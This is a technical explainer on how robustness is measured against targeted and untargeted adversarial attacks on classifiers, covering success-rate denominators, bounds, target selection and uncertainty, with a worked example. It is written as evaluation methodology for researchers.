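# Measuring targeted adversarial attacks and adapting untargeted robustness metrics

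## What targeted and untargeted attacks are and what robustness scores measure

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input, usually only slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds when the output is any class other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the output is the specific wrong class the attacker chose in advance, called the target. Researchers designed most standard robustness scores for untargeted attacks, so anyone running or judging a targeted evaluation needs to know what those scores measure before reusing them.

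NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies both targeted and untargeted attacks as evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model. Its taxonomy also uses "targeted" for poisoning attacks in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model fails on a few chosen inputs. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker chooses an output rather than particular inputs.

### Classifiers, logits and distances

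A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for each class, called a logit. For a photograph of a cat, the logits might be 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's output f(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

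An adversarial example is an input x' that is close to a real input x but misclassified by the model. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the image classifier Inception v3 misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no human could see.

Defining "close" requires a measure of distance, and most work on images uses an L_p norm. Suppose an attacker changes two pixels of a greyscale image, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

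- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move the input. Under L∞ with ε = 8/255, a common setting for small colour images, the attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum.

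Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception exactly, and for some inputs the norms are irrelevant. An attacker disguising a malicious program, for example, can change any amount of it as long as it still does its damage. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the norms on the grounds that a model that cannot resist even small L_p changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, although a model that does resist them may also fail.

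### The attacker's goal

The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker under which a robustness claim is supposed to hold. Carlini and colleagues say a threat model should specify the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs, with grey-box attacks in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing in the white-box setting, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against one who knows less.

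What the attacker wants is where targeted and untargeted attacks part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define them for an input x with true class y and a modified input x' close to x:

- untargeted: f(x') ≠ y
- targeted: f(x') = t, for some selected class t ≠ y

A common method of searching for x', projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the budget. It computes how a loss function changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, moves the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. In an untargeted attack, the steps usually increase the model's loss on the true class, while in a targeted attack they increase its confidence in t.

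Defenders sometimes care about only one kind of error. The makers of a malware detector worry about malicious programs that pass as benign, and Carlini and colleagues note that they may have no interest in benign programs flagged as malicious. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) accordingly builds its gradient-based attacks from the 3,104 malicious programs in its test set. However, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also covers benign files altered to look malicious, which do not endanger the system directly but do increase the number of false alarms.

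When there are only two classes, malicious and benign, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal for any given file, because there is only one wrong answer. With three or more classes, the goals differ.

### What the standard scores measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under an untargeted attack within the budget, so it depends on both clean accuracy and how often the attack succeeds. A model with 90% clean accuracy that loses half of its correct answers under attack has a robust accuracy of 45%, and so does a model with 50% clean accuracy that loses a tenth of them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates the two factors by also reporting the attack's success rate on correctly classified inputs alone.

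Robust accuracy also means little without the perturbation budget ε at which it was measured. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, scores each model at one fixed budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget and found that nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five positions under L2.

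Worst-case loss replaces the yes-or-no question with a degree. For each input, take the highest loss that any change within the budget can produce, then average over the inputs:

mean over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x'), y) over all x' within ε of x ]

The usual loss L is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For the cat above, it is −ln 0.67, about 0.4. If the worst permitted change lowers the cat probability to 0.2, the loss rises to about 1.6. The loss is the same whether the lost probability went to dog or to truck, so the score is untargeted.

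The smallest perturbation is the shortest distance an attacker must move an input before the model errs. Evaluators report its mean or median over the inputs. Carlini and colleagues define it for either goal, minimising the distance over all x' with f(x') ≠ y for an untargeted attack or over all x' with f(x') = t for a targeted one. The same distances give robust accuracy, which Scionis and colleagues define as the share of inputs whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. If three images have smallest perturbations of 1/255, 2/255 and 6/255, the mean is 3/255, the median is 2/255, and the robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 is one third.

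### Upper and lower bounds

Evaluators usually can't compute these scores exactly, so they publish a bound instead. There are too many permitted changes to try them all, and *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the ranking, notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. Each adversarial example it finds proves that one input is not robust, but a failed search proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. Barring mistakes, measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low, and a stronger attack brings it closer to the true value, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. It is hard to tell from the score alone how large the overestimate is. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and brought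 the measured accuracy of every one well below the original claim, even though the inventors had tested nearly all of them with attacks designed for the purpose.

A lower bound comes from a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output in a specified way. One simple method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range the budget allows and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for each logit. If the lowest possible logit of the true class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges grow wider than necessary as they pass through the layers, so the method fails to certify many robust inputs.

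The directions flip for worst-case loss, where a larger number means a less robust model:

| Score | An attack gives | A certificate gives |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Smallest perturbation | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Worst-case loss at ε | a lower bound | an upper bound |

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for the same models. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 so that a verifier could prove things about it, and tested it under L∞ with ε = 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 79.21%. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, left 68.39% of the images correctly classified, and the verifier certified 65.08%. So the true robust accuracy on those images lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. Subtraction accounts for every image:

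- the model misclassified 20.79% without any attack;
- AutoAttack broke a further 10.82%;
- 3.31% remain undecided, with neither an adversarial example nor a proof;
- the verifier proved the remaining 65.08% safe.

Its teacher network scores better when tested with attacks, with 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% under AutoAttack. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero. The teacher may still be robust, but the only evidence for its 72.41% is that one set of attacks failed.

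Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate's proof usually covers a specific set of inputs and guarantees nothing about any others. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, adds that a certificate can exist for an input that has already been tampered with, in which case it certifies the wrong answer. An evaluator can rule this out on a test set, where the true classes are known, but the operator of a deployed system generally can't.

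### Every targeted hit is an untargeted hit

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because if f(x') = t and t ≠ y, then f(x') ≠ y. For example, if the attacker's target is "truck" and the model classifies an image of a cat as a truck, the attack succeeds under both definitions. The converse fails whenever there are three or more classes. If the model classifies the cat as a dog instead, the attack succeeds under the untargeted definition but fails under the targeted one.

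The containment also applies to success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines the untargeted rate as the fraction of inputs in a data set whose outputs differ from y, and the targeted rate as the fraction of the same inputs whose outputs equal the named class. For any single batch of modified inputs, the targeted rate therefore cannot exceed the untargeted rate.

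An attack's targeted success rate can be much lower than its untargeted success rate. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), which studies a malware detector with several benign classes, reports the share of malicious programs that the detector assigns to any benign class, the share it assigns to one named benign class, and the second as a fraction of the first. In a hypothetical example, if the detector assigns 60 of 100 malicious programs to benign classes, including 15 to the named class, the untargeted rate is 60%, the targeted rate is 15%, and the fraction is one quarter.

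The untargeted success rate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the targeted rate only when both are measured on the same batch of adversarial examples, or when the searches are perfect. When an evaluator runs the two attacks separately, the targeted one sometimes finds adversarial examples that the untargeted one missed. Carlini and colleagues warn that targeting each wrong class in turn can beat a single untargeted run, because lowering the true class's score and raising another class's score are different searches. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Scionis and colleagues therefore include targeted runs in an untargeted evaluation, using the target class only to guide the search and counting any misclassification as a success. If the targeted rate is higher than the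 untargeted rate on the same inputs, the untargeted search was too weak, and the evaluator can correct the untargeted rate by including the targeted successes.

Tramèr and colleagues remark in a footnote that most authors evaluate on whichever result is stronger. For a new attack, that is the targeted result, because a targeted success is automatically an untargeted success. For a new defence, it is the untargeted result, because a model that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner, who proposed attacks, left untargeted ones out of their paper. Melis and colleagues, who proposed a way to train robust models, report accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy, which are both untargeted scores.

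Both habits are logically sound, but each inference works in only one direction. A failed targeted attack is weak evidence that the model is robust, because another wrong class may have been easy to reach. A successful untargeted attack doesn't show whether the attacker could have got the class he wanted. The defence-side inference also requires the model to be truly robust, and an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness.

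Suppose someone wants to know how often an attacker could make the network of Melis and colleagues label an image as a truck. For the 65.08% of images with a certificate, the attacker can't, because the proof rules out every wrong class. For the 10.82% that AutoAttack broke, the published score records only that the network stopped predicting the true class. It doesn't show whether getting the label "truck" would have taken a slightly larger change to the image or been far beyond what the attacker could do.

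## Deciding what counts as a success and over which inputs to count

To calculate a success rate, an evaluator has to decide which outputs count as successes and which attempts to include in the denominator. These choices vary across published evaluations and can change the rate by several percentage points even when the model and the attack stay the same.

### Six images and four classes

Suppose a classifier has four classes (cat, dog, ship and truck) and an evaluator tests it on six images. For each image and each wrong class, the table gives the smallest L∞ change, measured in steps of 1/255, that makes the classifier output that class. We assume these distances are exact.

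| Image | True class | Clean prediction | To cat | To dog | To ship | To truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | – | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | cat | cat | – | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | dog | dog | 4 | – | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | ship | ship | 11 | 12 | – | 5 |
| 5 | truck | truck | 13 | 14 | 10 | – |
| 6 | ship | truck | 9 | 7 | – | 0 |

The distance from image 6 to truck is 0 because the model already mistakes that ship for a truck.

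The budget is now 8 steps. Each image has three possible targets, so images 1 to 5 make 15 image-target pairs. The attacker can reach the target in 6 of them: dog and ship on image 1, dog on image 2, cat and truck on image 3, and truck on image 4. Image 6 adds three pairs and two successes, truck and dog, which makes 8 of 18. An untargeted attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 but not on image 5, so it scores 4 of 5, or 5 of 6 with image 6 included.

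The targeted success rate is therefore 40% or 44%, and the untargeted rate is 80% or 83%, depending on whether the evaluator counts image 6. The model already labeled that image a truck, so the truck hit required no attack. But excluding the whole image also discards the dog hit, for which the attacker had to change the output from truck to dog.

### Whether the target has to rank first

A targeted attack usually counts as a success only if the target t is the model's top-ranked class, f(x') = t. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use this rule for ordinary attacks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a comparison of 18 image classifiers. When they transfer adversarial examples from one model to another, they also use a looser rule that only requires the target to be among the top k classes.

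The looser rule makes sense for a system that shows users several guesses, such as a photo search that lists five labels. But it counts some targets as successes before the image has been modified. In the earlier cat photograph, dog already ranks second, so the target "dog" succeeds without any attack when k = 2. A top-k success also doesn't require a misclassification. If the model ranks the target "truck" second and still outputs cat, the attack has succeeded by the targeted measure but failed by the untargeted one.

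An evaluator who uses a top-k rule should exclude input-target pairs whose target is already in the top k before the attack, and should also report the top-1 rate. Some evaluators use a stricter rule and require the target's score to exceed every other class's score by a set margin.

### Which inputs and pairs to count

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original input x correctly. Many require it, while others count any x' that the model classifies differently from x.

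The main argument for counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack is that the model's own mistakes shouldn't count as attack successes. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also take in images and text, restricts its success rate in this way for this reason.

Counting only correctly classified inputs makes models harder to compare, because each model gets different inputs right. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses the same 1,000 photographs, one per class, for every ImageNet model, but warns that the denominator N, the number of photographs a model classifies correctly, may differ between models. Su and colleagues likewise drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs and excluded those each model misclassified. The published accuracies of their 18 models range from 41.5% to 82.7%, so the least accurate model's success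 rate is probably based on about half as many photographs as the most accurate model's.

One remedy is to keep only the inputs that every model classifies correctly, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* does. When Su and colleagues tried this as a check, only 327 of their 1,000 photographs were left, though the results agreed with their main ones. Photographs that even the weakest of 18 models recognises are probably easier than average, so I expect a success rate measured on them to describe easy inputs best.

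Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, use different denominators for the two kinds of attack. With N test inputs, of which the model classifies M correctly, their rates are:

- untargeted: (inputs that are right before the attack and wrong after it) / M
- targeted: (inputs that the model assigns to the target after the attack) / N

Each input gets one target, drawn at random from the wrong classes. In the six-image example, the targets might be dog, dog, cat, truck, ship and truck. At a budget of 8, the attacker reaches every target except the ship on image 5, so the targeted rate is 5 of 6, or 83%. The untargeted rate is 4 of 5, or 80%. Both searches are perfect here, so the targeted rate is higher because the denominators differ, not because the untargeted search is weak.

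Su and colleagues avoid this by excluding misclassified images from both rates. This also removes every pair whose target is the clean prediction, because the model classifies all the remaining images correctly and the targets are always wrong classes.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* counts untargeted successes over the correctly classified inputs. For targeted attacks, it excludes inputs that belong to the target class or are already classified as it. Image 6 is therefore counted for cat and dog but not for truck, which gives 7 successes in 17 image-target pairs. The paper argues that an accurate classifier usually misclassifies only a negligible share of inputs as the target class before the attack.

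An evaluator who relies on a software library takes on its denominator too. MindArmour is a library for testing robustness, and the rule in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations.attack_evaluation* (2019) comes down to this:

```
if targeted:
    hits = count(new_label == target)
else:
    hits = count(new_label != true_label)
rate = hits / number_of_inputs
```

The code never receives the clean predictions, so the evaluator has to remove images like image 6 beforehand. It also doesn't check the size of the change against a budget. The `targeted` setting is off by default, and MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations* documentation lists the same default for a later version. If someone forgets to turn the setting on and an attack meant to get image 1 classified as a truck gets it classified as a dog, the library records a success.

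Here is what each rule gives for the six images at a budget of 8, if the attacker tries every wrong class and never misses a reachable one:

| Rule | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 4/5 (80%) | 8/18 (44%) |
| Su and colleagues | 4/5 (80%) | 6/15 (40%) |
| *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* | 4/5 (80%) | 7/17 (41%) |
| MindSpore, with no images removed | 5/6 (83%) | 8/18 (44%) |

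The rule of Su and colleagues is the safest default when readers will compare the two rates, because it computes both over the same images. An evaluator who keeps misclassified inputs should at least drop the pairs where the model already predicts the target class, and report how many were dropped.

The method of averaging can change the result even when the pairs are the same. The 7 hits in 17 pairs are 1 of 4 for cat, 3 of 5 for dog, 1 of 4 for ship and 2 of 4 for truck. Pooling the pairs gives 41%, while averaging the four rates gives 40%. The gap can be much larger when some classes have many more inputs than others. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks models that recognise objects in radar images, averages over classes, while *MissClick* (2026), which attacks models that choose where to click on a screen, pools its results.

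*MissClick* also measures the two rates over different inputs, because only 896 of its 1,272 tasks contain another screen element that could serve as a valid target. The untargeted rate uses all the tasks that the model gets right, while the targeted rate uses only those among the 896. To compare the two rates fairly, an evaluator would have to recompute the untargeted rate on the smaller set.

Studies of transfer between models sometimes use an even narrower denominator. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) takes the targeted examples that succeed on the surrogate, the model the attacker can inspect, and reports the share that also succeed on the other model. If 20 of 100 inputs reach the target on the surrogate and 10 of those also reach it on the other model, this transfer rate is 50%, although only 10% of all inputs reach the target on both models.

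### Whether the changed input is valid

An attack should count as a success only if the modified input satisfies the attack's constraints. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* requires the predicted label to change, the total change and the largest single change to stay within their limits, and every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

Rounding can undo a hit that passes these checks. An attack usually computes with fractions, but an ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attack changes every pixel value by 0.4, saving the image erases the whole change. Rounding can also push an image over budget. Raising 10,000 pixel values by 0.6 each gives an L2 distance of 60, but after rounding, each change becomes 1 and the distance becomes 100. Rounding can't push an image over an L∞ budget that is a whole number on this scale, because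 it can't move a pixel value past a whole-number limit.

The simplest safeguard is to save the image in the format the deployed system receives, reload it, then measure its distance from the original and classify it. If the image fails either check, the attempt counts as a failure and stays in the denominator.

A change can also be so large that the target becomes the right answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no budget can always succeed by turning the input into a real instance of another class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* sets out three definitions of an adversarial example that treat this case differently:

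- prediction change: the new output differs from the old output;
- corrupted instance: the new output differs from the true class of the original input;
- error region: the new output differs from the true class of the changed input.

If an attacker repaints a cat as a truck and the model outputs "truck", the attack succeeds under the first two definitions and fails under the last. For small changes and an accurate classifier, the three definitions give nearly the same results. When the results might differ, someone has to look at the changed inputs. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports a separate rate that counts a successful input only if it passes a check that its correct label hasn't changed. Inputs that fail the check stay in the denominator.

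### Randomized models and repeated attempts

Some defences add fresh random noise each time the model runs, so the model may classify the same modified image as a truck on one run and a cat on the next. The result of a single run therefore depends partly on luck. It is better to run the model on each finished image many times, with random draws that the attack didn't use in its search, and to report the average share of runs that output the target. If the target is "truck" and the model outputs it in 6 runs out of 10, the image counts as 0.6 of a success.

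That average describes an attacker who gets one try. If he can submit the same image three times and needs only one success, his chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The threat model should therefore include the number of tries allowed. Carlini and colleagues also ask evaluators to state what the attacker knows about the randomness, and to check that the attack works when the randomness is fixed at one value. If it fails even then, the attack is probably faulty.

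The same issue arises when the attacker prepares several versions of one input. *DecisionRobust* defines a sample-level rate, which counts an input as broken if any version succeeds, and a candidate-level rate, which counts every version separately. If there are ten independent versions and each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the expected candidate-level rate is 10% and the expected sample-level rate is 65%.

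When an evaluator runs several attack methods, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best result for each input before averaging. In a targeted evaluation, this means taking the best result for each input-target pair. If two methods each succeed on 4 of the 15 pairs and 2 of those pairs are the same, together they succeed on 6, so the result to report is 6 of 15.

### Reporting three outcomes

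An attack on a correctly classified input has one of three outcomes: the model keeps the true class, outputs the attacker's target, or outputs another wrong class. A targeted success rate counts both the first and third as failures, so evaluators should record them separately.

The distances in the six-image example fix the 6 hits but only some of the misses. All three attempts on image 5 must leave it as a truck, since its nearest wrong class is 10 steps away. On image 1, an attack aimed at truck fails at a budget of 8, but it may well turn the cat into a dog on the way. One possible run over the 15 pairs looks like this:

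| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True class kept | 5 | 33% |
| Target reached | 6 | 40% |
| Other wrong class | 4 | 27% |

The middle row gives the targeted success rate. Adding the last row to it gives the share of targeted attempts that caused any error, 67%. This is lower than the 80% from a dedicated untargeted attack, partly because it is measured over image-target pairs rather than images, so a hard target lowers the rate even when the image is easy to get misclassified.

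Two models with the same 40% targeted success rate can differ greatly in the other rows. One may keep the true class in the remaining 60% of attempts, while the other outputs a wrong class every time, so the attacker can always cause an error but often not the intended one. Inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack need a fourth row, because the attack may accidentally restore the true class.

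Some papers already report most of this information as a pair of rates. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) reports a targeted success rate and a fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changed. Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran five attacks on three image classifiers, once with targets similar in meaning to the true class and once with dissimilar ones. When the language-and-image model CLIP chose the targets, the average targeted success rate was 55% for similar classes and 39% for dissimilar ones. The fooling rate was at least 80% for similar classes and 77% for dissimilar ones. So the attacks changed the label about as often in both cases, but reached the target much less often when it was dissimilar. With dissimilar targets, roughly 38% of the images changed label without reaching the target.

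That subtraction is only approximate, because the fooling rate compares the new label with the old prediction rather than the true class. If an attack on image 6 changed the output from truck back to ship, the fooling rate would count the correction as a success. *SAIPAS* uses "fooling rate" for a different quantity, the share of correctly classified inputs that become misclassified. Anyone who reuses a fooling rate has to read its formula, and even the formula may be wrong. Filus and Cruz-Duarte print a formula for targeted success that counts outputs that differ from the target, although their text makes clear that they mean outputs equal to it.

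For injection attacks, *DecisionRobust* reports the share of inputs that lead to a wrong decision and the share that lead to the attacker's chosen decision, both over the same denominator, which makes it easier to subtract one from the other.

### How uncertain the rate is

If 40 of 100 independent attempts reach the target, the observed rate is 40%, but another sample of 100 would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its limits are:

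[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, 40 in 100 gives an interval of about 31% to 50%. The untargeted result of 4 in 5 from the worked example gives 38% to 96%. That interval is too wide to judge a model, so the example's six images only illustrate the arithmetic.

An attack that fails in all 100 attempts may still have a true success rate of about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This calculation accounts only for sampling error and ignores the possibility that the attack might be weak.

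The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts at different targets on the same image usually aren't. If an image is near many class boundaries, the attack may succeed for every target, while on a very clear image it may succeed for none. If an evaluator tries five targets on each of 20 images and gets 40 successes, the extreme case is that all five attempts succeed on 8 images and none succeed on the other 12. The evaluator has then effectively observed 8 successes in 20 images, and the interval widens from 31–50% to 22–61%.

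The usual solution is to resample by image, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the targets of each drawn image along with it, and compute the targeted success rate.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

From images 1 to 5, one draw might be 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. These have 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 hits, so the rate for that draw is 7 of 15, or 47%. To compare two models on the same images, the evaluator should use the same draws for both and look at the range of the difference. Resampling fails when there are no hits, because every draw then gives zero. A cautious evaluator then bases the upper limit on the number of images. With no hits on 20 images, the upper limit is about 14%, however many targets each image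 had.

### A baseline of random noise

A large enough disturbance of any kind makes a model err, so some successes have little to do with the attacker's skill. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* raises this concern about transfer attacks, which researchers prepare on one model and try on another. These attacks are usually untargeted and have a budget of 16/255, which is large enough that a high success rate may reflect general damage to the image. The paper therefore makes untargeted attacks at 4/255 its main test. It adds targeted attacks at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong class. It advises against relying on targeted transfer attacks at 4/255, where most attacks succeed almost 0% of the time.

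An evaluator can measure the effect directly by replacing the attack with noise of the same size. For an L∞ budget of 8/255, the evaluator could raise or lower every pixel value by 8 steps at random, clip the result to the valid range, and record the same three outcomes for the same pairs. If the attack reaches the target in 40% of the pairs, general damage explains very little of that result when noise reaches the target in 2% of them, but may explain most of it when noise does so in 30%.

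Evaluators should also report the baseline separately for each target class, because noise may push many images into the same class. If a model tends to classify grainy images as dogs, for instance, an attack aimed at "dog" would score well even if it did little to steer images toward that class. An average over all targets could hide this effect.

One draw of noise per pair is enough for the baseline. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing at least 10,000 draws per input to find out whether random search succeeds where the attack failed. Taking the best of 10,000 draws is itself an attack, so its success rate belongs with the attack results, not in the baseline.

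## Choosing the target classes

In a targeted attack, the evaluator must choose a target class for each image, and this choice can change the result more than anything else in the set-up. In the six-image example, with a budget of 8 steps, the targeted success rate on the five correctly classified images is 80%, 40% or 0%, depending on which wrong classes the evaluator picks.

### Easiest, random and hardest targets

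Carlini and Wagner choose targets in three ways:

- easiest target: attack every wrong class and keep the one that was least difficult to reach;
- random target: draw one wrong class, with equal chances for all of them;
- hardest target: attack every wrong class and keep the one that was most difficult to reach.

They call these the best, average and worst case, where "best" means best for the attacker. In security, "worst case" usually means the worst outcome for the defender, which here occurs with the easiest target, so the terms are easy to misread.

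For the five images, the choices look like this, with distances in steps of 1/255:

| Image | Easiest target | Hardest target | Targets within 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cat) | dog, 2 | truck, 9 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 (cat) | dog, 3 | truck, 12 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 (dog) | cat, 4 | ship, 9 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 (ship) | truck, 5 | dog, 12 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 (truck) | ship, 10 | dog, 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Success at 8 steps | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

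The easiest-target rate measures how often the attacker can cause some error, so with a perfect search it equals the untargeted rate. The random-target rate, in the last column, measures how often the attacker can get a class chosen at random. The hardest-target rate measures how often the attacker can get whichever class he wants. A hardest-target rate of 0% means only that every image has at least one class the attacker can't get, and it can change quickly with the budget. At 9 steps, it jumps to 40%, while the easiest-target rate stays at 80%.

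Carlini and Wagner measured the gap on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their attack searches for a change that is small in L2 and makes a penalty function zero. The best of the seven penalties they tried, which they call f6, is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or zero if it doesn't. They kept pixel values between 0 and 1 with a change of variables, writing each pixel as a function whose output is always in that range. On 1,000 images, the attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distance of 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

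The 100% success rate matters because the mean distances include only successful attacks. With the f2 penalty, which uses probabilities instead of logits, success fell from 80% for the easiest target to 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest. The mean distance also fell, from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93. Harder targets had smaller mean distances only because the attack failed on most of the images that needed larger changes.

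The gap also depends on how good the attack is. Carlini and Wagner's finished L2 attack, which can restart from several random points, needed L2 distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 to reach the easiest, a random and the hardest target on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. The hardest target was 1.9 times as far away as the easiest, compared with 3.1 before. The two runs may not have used the same images, but I'd guess that much of the original gap came from the search rather than the model. A weak attack exaggerates the gap further. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, reached the easiest target on all of the MNIST images, a random target on 42% and the hardest on none, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use a step of any size.

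### Runner-up and least likely classes

Finding the easiest and hardest targets takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Many evaluators therefore guess them from the model's output on the clean image. The runner-up is the wrong class with the highest probability, and the least likely class is the one with the lowest:

t = the class y with the smallest p(y | x)

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) uses the least likely class as the target to get "more interesting mistakes" than an untargeted attack produces. For a good classifier, that class usually has little in common with the true one, so the attack makes the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane, for example. According to the paper, untargeted attacks are sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all very different from each other.

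The runner-up isn't always the easiest target. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows why for a linear classifier, in which each class i has a weight vector w_i and its logit is the product of w_i and the input. The L2 distance at which class i overtakes the predicted class c is:

(logit of c − logit of i) / ‖w_i − w_c‖

The numerator is the logit gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the input moves. The earlier cat photograph has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. If the denominators are 1 for dog and 4 for truck, dog overtakes cat at a distance of 1 and truck overtakes it at 0.5. Truck is therefore the easiest target, although an evaluator might have reported it as the hardest because it is the least likely class.

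The formula gives the exact distance to the closest class but only a lower bound on the distance to any other target, because the target must score higher than every other class, not just the originally predicted one. Neural networks aren't linear, so for them the formula is at best an approximation.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) measures how much the choice matters for an attack that prepares images on several surrogates and then queries the victim model, here the ImageNet classifier DenseNet-121:

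| Target | Model's probability for it before the attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 |
| From the NeurIPS 2017 list | close to 0 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Least likely | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 |

The success rates are nearly the same, so the difference is mainly in the number of queries. The targets in the NeurIPS 2017 list, which was published with the images of an adversarial attack competition, are already fairly hard, judging by the model's probabilities. Most random targets on ImageNet are probably hard too, since a class drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones has only a 1% chance of being among the ten most likely.

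### Testing only some of the targets

Carlini and Wagner say they approximated the easiest and hardest targets on ImageNet from 100 randomly chosen classes. Sampling makes the easiest target look harder than it is and the hardest look easier, because the sample usually misses the true extremes. On average, the easiest of 100 classes drawn from 999 is about the tenth easiest overall. However, the paper's results table labels the columns "untargeted" and "least likely", so it is unclear which rule produced the published distances of 0.32 and 2.22.

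Suppose an attacker can reach 5 of the 999 wrong classes for some image. The probability that a sample of 100 contains none of the five is:

(899 × 898 × 897 × 896 × 895) / (999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995) ≈ 0.59

With five reachable classes among the 999 possible targets, a single random target has a 0.5% chance of being reachable. The evaluator's sample of targets has about a 41% chance of including at least one reachable class. In the other 59% of cases, he records the image as safe from every target he tried. He would need about 450 targets for a 95% chance of including a reachable one.

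That 0.5% is correct for an attacker whose target is random, but badly wrong as an estimate of whether the attacker can reach any target at all.

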